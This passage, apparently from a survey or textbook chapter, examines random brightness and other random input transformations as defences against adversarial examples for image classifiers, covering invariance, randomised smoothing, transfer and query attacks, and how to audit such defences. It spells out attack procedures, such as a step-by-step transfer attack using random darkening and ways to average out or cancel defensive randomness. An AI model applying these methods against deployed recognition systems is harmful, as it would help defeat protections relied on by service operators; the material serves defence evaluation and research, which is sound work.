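In the 2022 tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, the random colour changes that reduced clean accuracy the least gave no protection. A random brightness change can stop an attack only if it changes the model's output, and a model whose output depends on brightness will also mislabel some unattacked images. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which proposes altering a model's reported scores instead of its inputs, lists these errors as a drawback of random input changes. The usual remedy is to train the network on randomly brightened images until brightness no longer affects its output, but an attacker can then attack it almost as if it had no defence.

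### The dilemma in a linear classifier

The linear classifier from the earlier example shows both sides of the problem. Let S be the sum of its weights and B the largest offset. An offset b moves the score by b · S, so a clean image with a positive score s gets the wrong label in some draws if

s < B · |S|

By the formula given earlier, an attacker who wants every draw to fail needs the undefended budget of s / Σ|wᵢ| plus an extra

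B · |S| / Σ|wᵢ|

The defender can therefore force the attacker to use a larger perturbation only by increasing B · |S|, which makes random errors possible on more clean images. If the defence adds 4/255 to the perturbation the attacker needs, the clean images that now get a wrong label in some draws are exactly those that an attacker could have pushed across the undefended boundary with less than 4/255.

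Training on random offsets makes S smaller. Suppose the training minimises the squared difference between the score and a target y of +1 or −1, and the offsets average zero. With d for the classifier's constant, the average loss over the offsets is

(w · x + d − y)² + Var(b) · S²

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises S. Training therefore pushes the sum of the weights towards zero, where brightness offsets have no effect. The penalty does not penalise the sum of their absolute values, which determines the attacker's influence.

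### Invariance and a one-number model of the defence

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made a similar argument for random input changes in general. They write F(x) for the label that the network gives without the defence, and call the network invariant if

F( t(x; θ) ) = F(x) for every image x and every draw θ

If a network gives every image the same label at any brightness, it does so for adversarial images too. When such a network mislabels the adversarial image x + r without the random brightness change, it also mislabels it in every draw, so even an attack that doesn't account for the defence succeeds. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues explain in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that training a model to recognise transformed images amounts to teaching it to ignore the transformation.

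Real networks meet this condition only partly, so Gao and colleagues studied a simplified problem in which they could calculate the effect of partial invariance exactly. Each "image" is a single number x, and its class is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean equal to the class label. The best classifier reports the sign of x. The attacker can move x by up to ε in either direction.

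The defender adds a random number θ, with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, to the input x, like a brightness offset on a one-pixel image. The defended classifier outputs the sign of x + θ − k, where k is a threshold. Before training on transformed data, k is 0. Training moves it to 1, which cancels the average of θ. The defender can then take a majority vote over many draws, which cancels the remaining randomness.

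The next table gives the results, in per cent, for σ = 1 and ε = 1. Gao and colleagues measure robust accuracy only on examples that the classifier got right before the attack, which is a narrower definition than the one used earlier. The agreement figures in the second and third rows come from evaluating their formula numerically.

| Stage | Agreement with the undefended label | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
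|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 84.1 | 59.4 |
| Random offset, no training | 75 | 71.1 | 70.4 |
| Random offset with training | 82 | 76.0 | 65.8 |
| Training and majority vote | 100 | 84.1 | 59.4 |

Adding a random brightness offset raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Training the model to tolerate the offset, combined with voting, restores clean accuracy but returns robust accuracy to its level before the offset was added.

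### How the proof works

The proof in the paper's appendix shows that this happens steadily as k moves towards 1, not only at the stages in the table.

1. **Agreement rises.** The derivative of the agreement rate with respect to k is positive below k = 1 and negative above it, so agreement peaks at k = 1. Voting then raises it to 100%, because x + θ − 1 is centred on x and has the same sign as x in more than half of the draws.
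2. **Clean accuracy rises.** After the transformation, the two classes are centred on 0 and 2, and k = 1 is the best threshold between them. Voting removes the remaining errors that the noise causes.
3. **Robust accuracy falls.** With Φ₂ for the cumulative distribution of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 2, robust accuracy at ε = 1 is

[ Φ₂(k − 1) + Φ₂(1 − k) ] / [ Φ₂(k) + Φ₂(2 − k) ]

The two terms in the numerator always add up to 1 because the distribution is symmetric, and the denominator is twice the clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is therefore 50% divided by clean accuracy, so it falls whenever clean accuracy rises.

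At ε = 1, the defence therefore gives no real protection at any stage, because the attacker always leaves 50% of all examples correctly classified. The untrained defence scores higher only because it misclassifies more examples before the attack, and the score excludes those examples. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the apparent robustness of random defences in general to the errors that the randomness introduces.

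The same formulas give more mixed results for other budgets. This table shows the percentage of all examples still classified correctly after the attack.

| Budget ε | No defence | Random offset, no training | Random offset with training | Training and majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 63.8 | 69.1 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1.5 | 30.9 | 39.1 | 36.2 | 30.9 |

At the smallest attack budget, the random brightness offset causes more errors than it corrects. It helps only when the attack is strong enough to push most examples across the decision boundary, because the offset then moves some of them back. Training the model to tolerate brightness changes removes part of this gain, and voting removes the rest.

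This example is much simpler than a neural network classifying photographs. The attacker can change only one number, so the best direction is the same in every draw and noisy gradients don't affect the attack. The classifier can adapt only by moving its threshold, whereas a real network can learn to rely on different features of the image. The random number also has a mean of 1, while defenders usually draw brightness offsets symmetrically around zero. With a mean of zero, the untrained classifier would already have the best threshold. It would start with the results in the third row of the first table, and only the vote would change them.

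### What happens when real networks learn the transformations

Gao and colleagues also tested the trade-off on Imagenette, with a ResNet-34 network that classified 96.9% of clean images correctly. They protected it with one to six of BaRT's transformations in random order and took a majority vote over 500 draws. For the attack, they ran AutoPGD, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes, for 200 steps with a budget of 8/255 and no averaging. They ran it before and after training the network on transformed images for 30 epochs, or passes through the training set.

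The extra training raised clean accuracy to more than 90%, but the attack then succeeded on nearly every image. Stopping the training early would not have avoided this, because robustness fell considerably before the network regained most of its clean accuracy.

The six transformations were noise, two kinds of blur, swirling, rounding pixel values to a limited number of levels, and deleting random spatial frequencies. None of them changes brightness, contrast or colour balance, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about such changes. The colour groups that Sitawarin and colleagues tested are more directly relevant, and the results for them fit the pattern.

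A second experiment added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value of CIFAR-10 images. The attack targeted one fixed label, with 100 steps, 20 noise draws per step and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The results are in per cent.

| Noise standard deviation | Clean accuracy, before training | Clean accuracy, after | Attack success, before training | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
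| 0.12 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 52.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.25 | 14.7 | 77.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 12.3 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| 1.00 | 10.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

Random guessing would score 10% on these ten classes, so the untrained networks with near-perfect resistance were almost useless as classifiers. Training made them usable but also made the attack more successful. The trained networks kept some resistance, since the attack still succeeded less often on them as the noise increased.

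Training may also make the attacker's search easier. Gao and colleagues found smoother perturbations when they attacked ImageNet networks trained with stronger noise, even without averaging. They attribute this to smoother gradients in networks that have learned to tolerate the noise.

### Ordinary networks already tolerate brightness changes

Common training recipes already include random brightness changes, so a defender who adds them to an existing network may not avoid the training that weakens the defence. For example, the networks that Xie and colleagues used in 2017 had already learned from images altered within the same ranges as the defence.

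The undefended networks labelled every test photograph correctly, so their accuracy on clean photographs under random brightness, at least 99.6%, is also the share of photographs whose label stayed the same. By this rough measure, the networks were already almost completely invariant to brightness changes on clean photographs before anyone proposed random brightness as a defence.

The networks were much less invariant to brightness on DeepFool images, since random brightness changes restored the correct label on most of them. The argument from invariance is therefore incomplete, because a network can ignore brightness changes on ordinary photographs and still respond to them close to the decision boundary. But an attacker can avoid this region by pushing the image farther past the boundary, as FGSM usually does.

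The defender could train a network without brightness changes, or apply larger offsets at test time than in training. Either option should make the output depend more on the random offset, but would probably reduce accuracy on clean images. Xie and colleagues did not test either option.

A processing step can also make a model invariant to brightness offsets without any training. If the software subtracts each image's mean from its pixel values, an offset b raises both the pixels and the mean by b and cancels out, apart from the effects of clipping. Random brightness offsets applied before this step therefore have almost no effect.

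Gao and colleagues recommend looking for randomness that affects only adversarial images, or that switches between independent parts of a problem. For example, a spoken-keyword detector might recognise a word from different frequency bands, so that a perturbation in one band does not carry over to another. Changing the brightness does not divide an image in this way, because every randomly brightened or darkened copy contains the same picture and, apart from clipping, the same perturbation.

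### Why independent noise gives a guarantee

Gao and colleagues make one exception to their criticism of random defences, which is randomised smoothing. It adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value and reports the label that the network gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this most frequent label cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 length below

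R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most frequent label, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32. This result holds against any attack and requires no assumptions about the network.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one centred on x and the other on x + r. If r is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that no network can treat them very differently. For two labels, Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a network with a flat decision boundary at right angles to r. On the shifted cloud, such a network gives the correct label with probability

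Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖r‖/σ )

This stays above one half as long as ‖r‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A.

Random brightness changes produce a line of images instead of a cloud, because they add the same number b to every pixel of x. The brightened versions of x + r form a parallel line, and the two lines never meet unless r also changes every pixel by the same amount. For example, if r alternates between +8/255 and −8/255 from pixel to pixel, no brightness offset can turn x into x + r. A network could therefore classify every image on the first line correctly and every image on the second incorrectly, and testing random brightness changes of x would never reveal the errors.

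Noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), symmetric Gaussian noise certifies only a ball around the image, while asymmetric noise can certify regions of other shapes. If the noise has standard deviation σ₁ in the direction of uniform brightness and σ₂ in all other directions, the certified region extends a distance proportional to σ₁ in the first direction and to σ₂ in the others. Random brightness alone corresponds to σ₂ = 0, which shrinks the region to a line segment that contains only uniform brightness changes.

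This also explains why training on the noise helps randomised smoothing. An ordinary network isn't trained on very noisy images and may not recognise them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise that smoothing adds. The more reliably the network labels noisy images, the larger p_A and the certified distance become. Tolerance of independent noise limits how the network can respond in every direction, including the attacker's, while tolerance of brightness changes limits its response in only one direction.

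The guarantee lowers accuracy and covers only small perturbations. These are the 2019 results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, which normally has about 76% accuracy.

| Noise standard deviation | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%), with the L2 distance it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 at distance 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 37 at distance 1.0, and 19 at distance 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 12 at distance 3.0 |

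The usual per-pixel budgets are far larger than these certificates cover. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 12.2, four times the largest distance in the table. An L2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the same image, changes each value by only about 0.33/255.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Classifying an image without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure gave no answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified distance, which leaves the most frequent label unchanged but makes the vote too close for the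 procedure to answer.

### Certificates for brightness changes themselves

Some certificates guarantee that a brightness change will not alter the label. They apply the mathematics of randomised smoothing to the parameters of a transformation instead of the pixels. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) developed this approach in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* for transformations such as rotation, where the certificate covers a range of angles. Rotations are difficult to certify because, with interpolation and rounding, two rotations in a row do not exactly equal one larger rotation.

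Additive brightness is easier to certify because two offsets in a row equal their sum if no pixels are clipped. The proof for Gaussian noise then works with the brightness offset b in place of the image. If b has standard deviation σ_b and the most frequent label has probability p_A, that label remains the most frequent under any further offset smaller in magnitude than σ_b · Φ⁻¹(p_A). This bound takes p_B, the probability of the second most frequent label, as 1 − p_A.

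Gamma corrections combine by multiplication, because raising a pixel value to the power γ₁ and then γ₂ is the same as raising it to γ₁ · γ₂. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) develops certificates for this case. *GSmooth* (2022) extends the approach to transformations that do not combine as simply, such as pixelation, but certified accuracy is lower for those. *General Lipschitz* (2023) covers several changes at once, including contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 together with brightness offsets from −0.4 to 0.4. Its base networks were trained on images with the same kinds of random changes.

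A brightness certificate does not protect against an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which changes different pixels by different amounts. A network could have a certificate for every photograph in a test set and still misclassify all of them after PGD. If the network labels an adversarial image x + r "chihuahua" at nearly every brightness, the calculation certifies that wrong label over a whole range of offsets. Certified tolerance to brightness is useful for a camera that has to work in changing light, but in a random brightness defence, a certificate for the wrong label means that no offset in that range will restore the correct one.

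## Attacks without access to the model's gradients

The attacks that defeated random defences in 2018 and 2022 computed gradients through the defended network, so the attacker needed its parameters. Someone attacking an online service can usually only upload images and see the answers. This attacker can still run a transfer attack, which involves training or downloading a substitute network, creating adversarial images against it, and submitting those images to the real target. Another option is a query attack, in which the attacker submits many slightly different images and learns from the target's answers which changes help.

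A random defence disrupts query attacks much more than transfer attacks, because a query attack depends on comparing the target model's outputs and randomness makes every comparison unreliable. Transfer attacks don't need those outputs, so randomness does little to disrupt them.

### Random brightness inside a transfer attack

Transfer attacks often fail because the perturbation overfits the substitute. In a 2021 test on ImageNet, a plain iterative attack on Inception-v3 fooled that network on 99.9% of images but the similar Inception-v4 on only 22.6%. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Random Transformation of Image Brightness for Adversarial Attack*, compare this to a network that memorises its training pictures and does badly on new ones. A common remedy is to vary the training pictures, so the team varied the image's brightness during the attack.

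Their attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, with a running total v of zero and a step size α = ε/T for T steps.
2. With probability p, multiply all pixel values of the current image by a random factor r between 1/16 and 1. Otherwise leave the image as it is.
3. Compute the gradient of the substitute's loss on the result, and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
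4. Multiply v by μ and add the scaled gradient.
5. Move every pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of v, and return the image to the budget.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until T steps are complete.

The attack used a budget of 16/255, ten steps, μ = 1 and p = 0.5. The factor r only darkens the image, and at 1/16 it leaves a white pixel almost black. Darkening also shrinks the gradient with respect to the undarkened image, but the division in step 3 cancels this, so dark draws count as much as bright ones. Apart from the random factor, the procedure is an ordinary iterative attack with momentum. It closely resembles the adaptive attack that uses one draw per step, except that the gradients come from a different network.

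Yang and colleagues also combined random brightness with diverse inputs, a method that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. Cihang Xie and co-workers introduced diverse inputs in 2019, using for attacks the same transformation that Xie and colleagues had proposed as a defence in 2017.

The strongest test used seven networks, three of them with adversarial training. Yang and colleagues made images to fool six networks at once and tested them on the seventh, leaving out each network in turn. The table gives average success rates in per cent, calculated from the results for individual networks in the journal version, *Random Transformation of image brightness for adversarial attack*.

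| Attack | The six attacked networks | Seventh network, ordinary training | Seventh network, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 98.0 | 48.2 | 15.6 |
| With momentum | 98.4 | 68.9 | 25.2 |
| Momentum and random brightness | 95.1 | 80.8 | 50.8 |
| Momentum and diverse inputs | 89.2 | 80.9 | 47.8 |
| Momentum, brightness and diverse inputs | 90.1 | 83.4 | 72.1 |

Random brightness doubled the success rate of the momentum attack on adversarially trained networks. Adding it to the diverse-inputs method raised success from 47.8% to 72.1%, a gain of 24.3 percentage points (the preprint gives 23.5). The attacks with random transformations did slightly worse on the six networks used to create the adversarial images, as expected if they fitted those networks less closely.

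The combined attack fooled an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 on 65.4% of images. This type of network had resisted most FGSM images in the 2017 brightness test, although the combined attack had a larger budget.

In the journal version, attacks that multiplied the image by the same factor at every step often transferred better to unseen networks than attacks that drew a new factor each time, so the benefit did not depend entirely on randomness. Part of it seems to come from computing gradients on a darker image, where the network responds somewhat differently.

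Yang and colleagues optimised their perturbations over brightness factors far more extreme than a defender could use without losing accuracy on clean images. The perturbations should therefore survive random brightness changes well, although Yang and colleagues did not attack a defence that uses them. An attacker who wants only better transfer could thus defeat such a defence without knowing that it exists.

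### Perturbations that survive real changes of light

Attackers of face recognition systems have a practical reason to account for brightness changes, because cameras capture the same face under many kinds of light. In *On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems*, Singh, Momiyama and colleagues (2021) apply non-linear brightness changes while computing the perturbation. These changes, such as gamma, alter dark and bright pixels by different proportions, as real lighting can. Their method also uses curriculum learning, starting the optimisation with easy cases and moving on to harder ones. They report that the resulting perturbations stay effective under real brightness changes and outperform those from conventional methods in both digital and physical tests.

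An attack that allows for brightness changes can still fail. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) describes an attack that uses printed stickers. While designing the stickers, the attack estimates the lighting in each face photograph and adjusts their brightness to match. Its success changed only slightly between 30, 130 and 250 lux, except that it failed against one recognition network, ArcFace, at 250 lux. Stickers are much more visible than a perturbation within a budget of 8/255, so their success under different lighting is weak evidence of how a small perturbation would fare.

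### BaRT against substitute networks

In 2020, *Beware the Black-Box* tested nine defences, including BaRT, against transfer attacks of two strengths. The weaker attacker trained a substitute model on the original training images and labels. The stronger attacker trained it on labels returned by the defence, both for those images and for additional synthetic ones. The study left out attacks that rely only on queries because earlier work had found that they perform poorly against defences with even slight randomness.

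The next table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 under the momentum attack, with the full training set available to the attacker.

| BaRT transformations | Clean images | Substitute trained on original labels | Substitute trained on the defence's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 38.4 | 25.9 |
| 1 | 85.7 | 47.3 | 39.8 |
| 4 | 75.1 | 44.5 | 44.3 |
| 7 | 61.1 | 37.5 | 42.6 |
| 10 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

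Against the stronger attacker, four transformations raised accuracy on adversarial images by 18.4 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 17.7. In the weaker test, they raised accuracy on adversarial images by 6.1 points. The improvement was larger against the stronger attacker mostly because the undefended network's accuracy fell, while the defended network scored about 44% in both tests.

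With ten transformations, BaRT misclassified more than half of the clean images, so under a weak attack it was less accurate than the undefended network. For example, when the stronger attacker had only 1% of the training set, BaRT classified 46.8% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 79.3% for the undefended network.

BaRT did better on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Six transformations raised accuracy under the stronger attack from 11.1% to 41.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.2%. Colour changes cannot explain the improvement, because the researchers had to drop BaRT's colour-space and greyscale groups for single-channel pictures.

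These figures probably overstate BaRT's resistance to transfer attacks. The attacker used a small network as the substitute and made adversarial images on it without applying any of BaRT's transformations. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that including the transformations would have strengthened the attack.

### How random answers mislead a query attack

Some services return a score for every label, and others return only the top label. A score-based attack uses the scores to measure progress. Let f(x) be the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, so the attack succeeds once f falls below zero. The attacker proposes a small change u and keeps it if

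f(x + u) − f(x) < 0

The Square attack, a strong method that needs no gradients, changes the pixels in a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this thousands of times.

Against a random defence, the two answers come from different draws θ₁ and θ₂, and the attacker sees

f( t(x + u; θ₁) ) − f( t(x; θ₂) )

If the random brightness draws alter the scores more than the change u does, the sign of the measured score difference is close to random. The attacker then keeps many changes that hurt the attack and discards many that help it.

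The attacker can submit each image n times and average the scores. As with averaged gradients, the noise falls in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many queries. Suppose, for illustration, that a change truly lowers f by 0.02 and that the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between random draws. The difference between two averages then has a standard deviation of 0.1 · √(2/n), and the attacker judges the change correctly with a probability of about Φ(0.02 / (0.1 · √(2/n))).

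| Repeats per image | Noise in the comparison | Correct judgements | Queries for 10,000 proposed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 56% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 67% | 100,000 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 84% | 500,000 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 92% | 1,000,000 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 99.9% | 5,000,000 |

The last column assumes that the attacker remembers the average for the current image and queries only the new one. At $1 per thousand queries, 10 repeats would cost $100 per image and 500 repeats would cost $5,000. A change half as useful would need four times as many repeats for the same reliability.

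Reusing the old average can also make the attacker reject real improvements for a long time. He replaces it only when a new average is lower, so a lucky draw can leave him with a value well below the image's true score, which later changes must then beat. He can avoid this by measuring the current image again for each comparison, but this doubles the number of queries.

A decision-based attack uses only the model's top label. It typically locates the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between an image with the correct label and one with a wrong label. Near the boundary, a random defence can return either label, and one misleading result sends the search into the wrong half. The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority label. If the defence returns one label 60% of the time, identifying that label with 95% reliability takes about 65 queries.

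### Noise, cropping and rotation against the Square attack

*Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) compared three random defences against the Square attack. Random noise defence adds Gaussian noise to each submitted image, the second defence crops and resizes the image at random, and the third rotates it at random by up to 10 degrees in either direction. All the networks were adversarially trained. The attacker had a budget of 12.75/255 and tried 10,000 changes per image, with ten repeats each.

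| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 88.7 | 32.2 | 61.6 | 9.8 |
| With random noise | 87.8 | 53.5 | 56.7 | 18.1 |
| With random crop and resize | 88.1 | 53.5 | 59.9 | 27.5 |
| With random rotation | 88.7 | 54.4 | 59.1 | 25.6 |

Random noise raised accuracy under attack by 21.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.3 points on ImageNet. Cropping and rotation did about as well on CIFAR-10 and clearly better on ImageNet, with a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images. The gains were smaller on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracy under attack there rose from 8.6% to 14.8% with noise and 16.4% with cropping.

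Resizing and padding, which a gradient attack broke in 2018, also helped against the query attack. Accuracy on 200 ImageNet photographs was 28.0% with resizing and padding, 18.5% with random noise and 10.5% with adversarial training alone. The network in this test had adversarial training and the one in 2018 did not, but much of the difference between the two results must come from how little an attacker can learn from queries.

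The randomness was essential. On a CIFAR-10 network with 36.1% accuracy under attack, rotating every image by a fixed 5 degrees lowered accuracy to 31.7%, and by a fixed 10 degrees to 26.6%. With a fixed rotation, the outputs are consistent, so the attacker can optimise against the network as usual.

These results are compatible with the argument that training removes a random defence's protection, even though the networks were trained on randomly cropped images and, on CIFAR-10, on rotated ones. The training mainly makes the label stable. The scores can still vary by a few hundredths between draws, which hardly ever changes the label of a clean image but is enough to hide the small improvements a query attack relies on.

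The defender also had to combine many draws. Most results above use a majority vote over ten draws, or a sum of logits in the case of random noise. With a single draw per classification, the same defences did much worse on a CIFAR-10 network attacked with 50 repeats.

| Defence | Combined draws | Single draw |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| With random noise | 46.1 | 37.4 |
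| With random crop and resize | 48.4 | 26.4 |
| With random rotation | 49.8 | 39.0 |

Luck probably explains much of this drop. The test checked after every change whether the image fooled the model, and stopped at the first success. If an image has a 0.1% chance of being misclassified in any one random draw, at least one of 10,000 checks will almost certainly succeed. Ali and colleagues therefore also ran an attack that used its whole query budget and tested the final image by combining 100 draws. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was then 62.8% with cropping and 54.3% with noise. On 200 ImageNet photographs, it was 36.5% with cropping and 19.5% with noise.

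They conclude that 50 repeats seriously weaken random noise as a defence, but not cropping or rotation. The evidence is indirect, because they used different networks for the tests with 10 and 50 repeats. Rotation led noise by 0.9 points with 10 repeats, and with 50 repeats it led by 3.7 points on one network and 4.6 on another. They also acknowledge that more than 500 repeats might lower accuracy further, and that protection against transfer attacks is still an open problem.

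### What to expect from random brightness

None of these studies tests random brightness, contrast or gamma on its own against a query attack, so its effect can only be estimated. In the four-pixel linear classifier, an attacker with gradients needs only one draw, but random brightness would probably hide more from a query attacker. Raising the second pixel by 8/255 lowers the score by 16/255, but random offsets of up to 32/255 in either direction can move the score by as much as 64/255 between two queries. The attacker would correctly see that the change lowers the score in about 72% of single comparisons, and in about 97% if he averages ten queries per image.

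Large images could make the attacker's task harder. Suppose again that the weights are equal in size and random in sign. Changing 5% of the pixel values by 8/255 in one patch typically shifts the score only as much as a brightness offset of 1.8/255 on the whole image. The difference between two random brightness offsets has a standard deviation of about 26/255, so the attacker would need nearly 600 repeats to judge such a patch with 95% reliability.

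This protection also shrinks as the network learns to tolerate brightness changes, because its scores then vary less from one random draw to the next. The networks that Ali and colleagues took from a standard library had already been trained on random colour changes. A defender can measure the remaining protection by submitting one image many times and comparing the spread of its scores with how much a small patch changes them.

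### Randomising the scores instead of the image

A defender who only wants to mislead query attacks can change the model's output instead of the image. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random factor before computing probabilities. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one's logit is higher by 1, which gives it a probability of 0.73. A factor of 0.5 changes this to 0.62, and a factor of 2 to 0.88. An attacker who reduces the lead from 1 to 0.9 may therefore see the correct label's probability rise. The scaling never changes the top label, so clean accuracy stays the same, which random brightness cannot guarantee.

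The paper acknowledges that the method does not work against decision-based attacks, because they use only the label. Ali and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier defence that alters the logits. Transfer attacks also avoid this protection, because the finished image receives the same label with or without the scaling.

Even a score-based attacker may be able to get around a defence that multiplies all the logits by one random factor. From the logarithms of the reported probabilities, he can calculate the gap between the scaled logits of the correct label and its closest rival, and the gap between those of the correct label and a distant third label. Dividing the first gap by the second cancels the factor, so he could reduce this ratio towards zero without averaging over repeated queries. This is an algebraic argument, not an experimental result, and the method would fail if the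 service rounded its scores heavily or reported only the top two. Random brightness changes affect each logit differently, so their effect does not cancel exactly.

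## How to test a claim that a random defence works

In the query attacks by Ali and colleagues, the score of random cropping depended heavily on how many draws the defender combined and when the attack stopped. Tests that use gradient attacks are just as easy to get wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences, several of them random. Almost all the designers had already tried an adaptive attack, but the new attacks still lowered the accuracy of every defence substantially. The new attacks used only known techniques, so the fault lay in how the designers had run their tests.

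Someone auditing a random brightness defence can run six checks in this order.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Write down what the attacker can do, what he knows and what counts as success | The claim holds only if he does not know the distribution of the draws |
| Run PGD through the transformation, first with one new draw per step, then averaging several | Accuracy falls to the undefended level (the defence has failed), or barely falls below its level under an unaware attack (the test has probably failed) |
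| Raise the number of steps and draws | Accuracy is still falling at the largest numbers tried |
| Use exact gradients where they exist | Accuracy drops when they replace approximations |
| Enlarge the budget ε | Accuracy levels off above zero |
| Compare with the same model without randomness | The model is just as robust without it |

### The threat model

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask designers to state the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, because otherwise no experiment could contradict the claim. For random brightness, the statement should include the budget and the exact distribution of the offset b.

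The defender may keep something secret only if he can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A fresh offset for every image meets both conditions. An offset drawn once and kept secret fails the second, because an attacker with his own copy of the network can submit an image, read the scores and see which of the 65 possible offsets reproduces them.

Carlini and colleagues regard results against attackers who don't know about the defence as very weak evidence that it works. In an audit, these results are mainly useful as a baseline for the adaptive attack.

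### What counts as a successful attack

Suppose the defended network mislabels an attacked image in 30% of random brightness draws, and the attacker submits the image ten times. The network is wrong at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, about 97%, and wrong every time with probability 0.3¹⁰, about 0.0006%. If every test image were like this, robust accuracy would be 70% on average over fresh draws, about 3% if one error in ten counts as a successful attack, and almost 100% if all ten must be errors.

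| Share of draws with a wrong label | Wrong at least once in ten | Wrong in more than half of ten | Wrong in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | under 0.001% | practically 0% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 35% |

The same arithmetic applies to clean images. A network that mislabels each clean image in 5% of draws has a clean accuracy of 95% on average, but only 60% if an image counts as wrong when any of ten draws mislabels it. A tester should therefore score clean and attacked images by the same rule. Otherwise the tester will count errors caused by the brightness changes alone as successes for the attack.

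The right rule depends on how people will use the system. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) studies an attacker who resubmits the same image until the network mislabels it. The attacker needs to see only the label, not gradients or scores. If the network labels the image correctly with probability p in each draw, it labels it correctly in all N attempts with probability pᴺ. A version that reuses the same random numbers always gives the same answer, so resubmitting the image doesn't help. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment with randomised smoothing, the random version became less robust than the fixed one as the number of attempts grew, even when each answer was a vote over 100 noisy copies.

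A strict count of errors can also be unfair to a defence that averages many draws. *Stochastic Security* describes images whose label varied when the defence averaged about ten draws but was consistently correct with about 150. With only ten draws, an attack could be counted as successful on those images by luck. Ten draws are also too few to measure how often the network mislabels an image. If the true rate is 30%, the estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points with ten draws and 4 points with 150.

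The simplest precaution is to save the finished adversarial images and score them separately on new random draws. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) does this for defences that clean images with a random process. It re-scored images from an existing attack called DiffAttack and found substantially higher robust accuracy than had been recorded during the attack, presumably because some of the recorded successes were lucky draws.

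### PGD without averaging, then with it

A first test can use a fixed brightness offset. PGD should then defeat an ordinary network on nearly every image, so if it doesn't, the code probably has a bug. Tramèr and colleagues found such a bug in the tests of a defence that detects adversarial images. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with the margin loss, although the two success rates usually differ by a few points at most. The designers had left the sign function out of PGD, and the cross-entropy gradient can be smaller than 0.00001 when a network is confident, so the steps hardly changed the image.

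The next run draws one new random brightness change at each step, and the run after that averages over ten or twenty draws per step. Both attacks should do much better than one that ignores the randomness. If they don't, they are probably faulty, as happened with mixup inference.

Mixup inference blends the submitted image x with other images s, chosen at random, before classifying it:

0.6 · x + 0.4 · s

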